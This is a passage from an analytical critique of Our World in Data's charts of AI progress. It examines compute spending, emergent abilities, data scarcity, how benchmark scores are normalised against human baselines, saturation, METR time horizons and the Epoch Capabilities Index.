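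*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 70 million hours on an NVIDIA H100 chip at 40 percent utilization. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, or less than 2 percent of the quarter's spending. The rest presumably pays for serving users, running experiments and training models that Anthropic has not released.

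Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Under that assumption, doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37 percent. Samborska's charts count only final training runs, so they miss this second way that scale produces capability.

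Her strong claim therefore holds up reasonably well for pretraining up to 2023, the period covered by the 2024 study. If "scale" means training compute, which is what she charted, the claim is doubtful from 2024 onward. It is easier to defend if scale also includes the compute companies use for research and for answering questions, but nobody has published a breakdown that would test this.

### Do new abilities appear without warning?

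Samborska writes that scaling can give models new abilities abruptly. Her example is three-digit addition, which small language models failed at and larger ones handled easily. She argues that harmful behavior would be harder to anticipate and control if it appeared the same way.

She cites *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models scored near zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and then scores jumped.

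Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 3 percent. At 90 percent per digit it scores 59 percent, and at 99 percent it scores 95 percent. Steady improvement in the skill can therefore look like a leap in the score. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, much of the abruptness disappeared. Samborska mentions this objection in an endnote to her addition example, but her main text calls the change an abrupt leap.

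Later work suggests that scoring rules don't explain everything. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with scoring rules that give partial credit.

Her worry also holds up against part of Schaeffer's objection. Many harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, work only if every step succeeds, so a model's ability to complete them may change suddenly even when each underlying skill improves smoothly. A steady trend helps only if someone is measuring the right skill beforehand. But this is a weaker case for tracking model size than the one she makes. The Sonnet versions improved through reinforcement learning at nearly constant pretraining loss, and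 a chart of parameters or training data would not have predicted that.

Tracking is also the only response she recommends. She suggests that more investment and better hardware could bring significant improvements, possibly including unexpected abilities. In the article, she does not predict when human-level AI will arrive, estimate the probability of catastrophe or propose a policy program.

### Is the text running out?

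Samborska writes that some researchers expect useful training material to run out "within the next few decades". The paper she cites gives much earlier dates. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. They projected that, if trends continued, developers would train on datasets of that size between 2026 and 2032. Her wording better fits the first version, from 2022, in which the team expected high-quality text to run out before 2026 but lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050.

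Her own figures also point to an early date. GPT-4 used about 13 trillion tokens in 2023, and the stock is about 23 times as large. If training data triples every year, as she reports for language models, it would reach the size of the stock by early 2026. Actual datasets appear to have grown more slowly. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in April 2025. Tripling every year from GPT-4's total would have given well over 100 trillion by then.

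A developer that reaches the limit can still improve its models. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on that much new text. Patel and Han's result suggests that choosing text more carefully can also make up for having less of it, at least in small models. Samborska warns that training on machine-generated text could make models less accurate and more repetitive, citing experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. The damage is worst when generated text replaces human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoided this problem if the original data was kept.

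OpenAI's loss figures show no sign of a shortage so far, since the loss improved faster in 2026, the first year of the projected window. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which might not reveal a shortage of good prose.

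## What do the charts comparing AI test scores with human scores show?

Our World in Data's best-known chart of AI capabilities is *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which the team added in April 2024. It shows results on twelve benchmarks from 1998 to 2023, with one line for each benchmark. All the lines start far below a horizontal line that represents human performance, and most end near or above it.

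The data comes from *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 Contextual AI blog post by Douwe Kiela and three colleagues, not from Epoch AI. The chart's page lists Lucas Rodés-Guirao and Edouard Mathieu as its managers, and nothing links the chart to Samborska in particular.

Kiela and his colleagues drew the plot to criticize how AI is tested. They made the first version in 2021 to show how fast AI systems were saturating benchmarks, and to promote Dynabench, their platform for tests that keep changing. Their 2023 post opens with the claim that the ability to gauge AI "has never been worse". Our World in Data presents the same lines as a record of growing capabilities.

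The site's staff also renamed each benchmark. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, became "handwriting recognition". HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, became "predictive reasoning", and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult language tasks, became "complex reasoning". The new names change what a reader takes away, though the site classes its processing of this data as "minor". For example, a system can get a perfect score on "handwriting recognition" without being able to read letters, because MNIST contains only digits.

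### How the scale works

The benchmarks use different scoring rules, so Kiela's team put them on a common scale. In the site's version, the formula is:

plotted value = 100 × (score − human score) / (human score − first AI score)

The "first AI score" is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −100, and 0 is the human score. A value of −25 means AI has closed three quarters of the original gap.

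Two invented tests show what this hides. Both have a maximum score of 100 and a human score of 90.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| First AI score | 30 | 80 |
| Latest AI score | 75 | 87.5 |
| Latest score as plotted | −25 | −25 |
| Effect of one more point on the plotted value | +1.7 | +10 |
| Perfect score as plotted | +17 | +100 |

The two lines end at the same height, although AI is 15 points behind people on test A and only 2.5 points behind on test B. The slopes are just as hard to compare, because one extra point moves the line for test B six times as far as the line for test A. The line for test A also has to stop at +17, which could look like a slowdown even though the system has answered every question correctly.

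Crossings are more reliable because whether a line is above or below zero depends only on the AI score and the human score, not on the first AI score. A crossing at least means that an AI system scored higher than the human figure on that test.

Researchers also changed how they ran the tests. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a system on thousands of practice examples from the benchmark itself. They often gave later models only a few examples, or none. Contextual AI notes that this made the newer curves somewhat less steep, so the chart may understate how much progress sped up.

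### Who were the humans?

The human score on ImageNet, which tests sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds, comes essentially from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues explained in 2015 that he practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 more, with five guesses for each. He missed the right label 5.1 percent of the time. A second annotator, who had practiced less, missed it 12 percent of the time. The best system of 2014 had an error rate of 6.8 percent on Karpathy's images, so whether it had reached "human level" depended on which annotator it was compared with.

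For MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published two human scores. Crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, answered 34.5 percent of the questions correctly. Hendrycks's team estimated that experts would get 89.8 percent, using 95th-percentile scores on the real exams that supplied some of the questions and an educated guess for the rest. The best AI system in the original paper scored 48.9 percent, so AI had passed the crowd workers, the only people who took the test itself, before the chart's MMLU line begins. The chart can't be using the crowd workers' score as its human baseline, because the line would then have started above zero.

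SQuAD asks the reader to mark the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three crowd workers' answers to each test question, then treated the second answer as the human attempt and graded it against the others. It matched exactly 77 percent of the time, and most mismatches came from people marking a slightly longer or shorter phrase. A system can gain points by learning where crowd workers tend to start and end their answers, which has little to do with reading.

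On BIG-Bench Hard, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues reported scores of 67.7 percent for the average human rater and 94.4 percent for the best rater on each task. OpenAI's Codex scored 73.9 percent in the same 2022 paper. Contextual AI describes this benchmark as the one where AI still lagged behind humans in 2023, which suggests that it used 94.4 percent as its human baseline.

The human score on a test can also vary between studies. In 2016, Microsoft measured professional transcribers' error rate at 5.9 percent on Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls, and announced that its speech recognition had matched them. A few months later, IBM measured a human error rate of 5.1 percent, which no system had yet matched. The original paper on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, includes no human score, and Contextual AI doesn't explain what it used instead.

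The zero line therefore represents a careful amateur on one test, a hypothetical panel of excellent exam-takers on another, and crowd workers who disagreed about phrasing on a third. These baselines all appear at the same height on the chart, even though matching an average person is very different from matching an expert or the best person available.

### Does a higher score mean a greater ability?

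In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to a similar chart, which the journal Nature had taken from Stanford's AI Index. Her main point is that a system can beat people on a test named after an ability without beating them at the ability itself. She mentions a system that learned to spot skin cancer in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant growths. She writes that benchmarks are often named for what their makers hoped they would measure. Our World in Data's labels are even more open to this objection because the site chose broader names than the original ones.

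Samborska also warns that test questions may have been in the training data. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked this for GSM8K, the chart's "math problem-solving" benchmark, by writing new problems in the same style. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well as on the originals. Leaked questions had therefore inflated some scores but did not explain the overall rise.

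More recent evidence also suggests, though weakly, that leaked test questions are not the main cause of high scores. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found that those with public test questions saturated no faster than those with private ones. If leaks were the main cause, we would expect the public ones to saturate faster. But only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

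They mainly studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. They left human scores out of the definition because these are often missing or inconsistently measured. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, called the ratio *R*, and calculated *e*<sup>−*R*²</sup>. A result near 1 means that the top five models are indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones.

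That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for benchmark size. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. If the top five models score between 88 and 90 percent on 10,000 questions, the saturation index is about 0.8, which counts as high saturation. With the true number of questions it would be practically zero, because a two-point gap on 10,000 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. When they used the true numbers, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category. The "nearly half" figure is therefore uncertain, but the link with age is probably real.

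The chart is still useful despite these problems. A shortcut or leaked answer key for one test rarely helps on an unrelated one, so when systems improve on a dozen tests of language, images, speech and programming, the simplest explanation is that they got better at many things. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news, because when a valid test is saturated, AI can do the task it measures.

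The speed at which AI systems reach human scores is harder to interpret. They caught up within about a year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, and even faster on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, but took much longer on handwriting and speech. This is partly because progress has become faster, and partly because AI has less distance to cover when a test is introduced after it is already close to the human score. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark usually lasts one to three years, which is too short for any single test to show a long trend.

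### The newer charts of test scores

In November 2026 the human-comparison chart still ended in 2023. The site had scheduled an update for 17 December, though it is unclear where newer numbers would come from, since the source is a single blog post. Meanwhile, the team had added narrower charts that plot the plain percentage of correct answers.

Our World in Data's July 2024 chart *ImageNet* counts only a system's first guess for each image. Andrej Karpathy's human score allowed five guesses per image, so it can't be used as the human baseline on this chart.

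Our World in Data took its MMLU results from Epoch AI's collection. *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* shows each country's record, with Britain, France and Germany combined as "Europe". Some models were given example questions before the test and others were not, so a lead of about a point may only reflect how a developer ran the test.

MMLU scores also have little room left to rise. OpenAI reported about 92 percent for o1 in September 2024, above the 89.8 percent estimate for experts. On the older chart's scale, o1's score is about +5 and a perfect score would be +25. A perfect score would be suspicious, because Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A model that answered every sound question correctly and disagreed with the answer key on every faulty one would score 93.5 percent.

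FrontierMath is much harder, with 350 original problems in advanced mathematics, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* covers the 300 in the three easier tiers and leaves out the 50 in Tier 4. A model can write and run Python code while it works. It is graded only on its final answer, so a correct guess counts as much as a proof.

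The scores rose so quickly that the chart was out of date within months. A copy archived in April 2026 used data from 30 January. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier. Later that year, Epoch AI measured Claude Fable 5 at 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 percent on a revised Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

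OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and is the only developer with access to some of its problems, which is a reason to distrust OpenAI's own scores. That access can't explain the score of Anthropic's Fable 5, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 even though Anthropic had no such access.

The FrontierMath chart has no human line, but Epoch AI held a contest in 2025 in which eight teams of mathematicians and students tried 23 of the problems. The average team solved 19 percent in four and a half hours, and together the teams solved 35 percent. A current model would easily beat both figures, but a contest of that length could not show what a specialist could do in a week.

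### Measuring tasks by how long people need

AI performance can also be measured in human time instead of against a human score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

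METR's method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *k* is how sharply success drops off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. For an 80 percent chance, (*t* / *h*)<sup>*k*</sup> must equal one quarter, so the task has to be shorter than *h*. In METR's original data, the 80 percent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

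A Data Insight dated 14 May 2025, which has no byline in its archived form, introduced this work on the site. Our World in Data (2025) reported that the best AI systems could do software tasks that take people 20 minutes or more "fairly reliably", meaning 80 percent of the time. Before 2023, the limit was tasks that take people about ten seconds. Our World in Data cautioned that it is unclear how far the results generalize, and added that AI could handle tasks of days or longer if the trend continued for a few years.

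*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's figure for November 2026 as up to 27 hours. That figure is for 50 percent success, whereas the 20 minutes from 18 months earlier is for 80 percent. If the 50 percent figure were still five times the 80 percent figure, 27 hours would correspond to about 5.4 hours at 80 percent, a 16-fold increase, with a doubling every 4.5 months. Comparing 27 hours directly with 20 minutes would give an 81-fold increase, with a doubling every 2.9 months. Kinniment and colleagues give a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's own trend.

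Even the corrected comparison is rough, because the tasks are different. METR revised its task set in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cautions that growth rates from the two sets are not directly comparable over the whole period, because METR did not retest models from before 2023. The November update then added much longer tasks.

The Data Insight's 20-minute figure also has a weakness, because it falls in a range where a small improvement in a model produces a large jump in its time horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, while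 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had to estimate some of them because nobody finished those tasks. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), plausible changes to the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, the range would be roughly 12 to 62 hours. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one horizon, unless METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

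A horizon of 27 hours applies to tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for three days. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

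Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such estimates with what OpenAI and Google have reported about their internal use of AI. He finds that at 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The gap is probably less certain than these figures suggest, because he inferred the horizons from the models' scores on another index instead of using METR's measurements. Still, estimation error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

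### One index from many tests

Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built because individual benchmarks don't stay useful for long. It uses the same idea as the Rosetta Stone paper. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, each model gets a single ability score, and an S-shaped curve connects the two. Epoch AI can then compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests.

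Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 later that month. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154.

Small differences on the index don't reliably show which model is more capable. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so there is more than a one in four chance that the order is wrong. The points also have no natural unit, so a model that scores 174 is not 13 percent more capable than one that scores 154.

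The index has no line for human performance, and adding one would be difficult. Most people find the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single scale can't rank people and models correctly on both tests, and any chart with one zero line for "humans" has the same problem.

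A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good work, either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.
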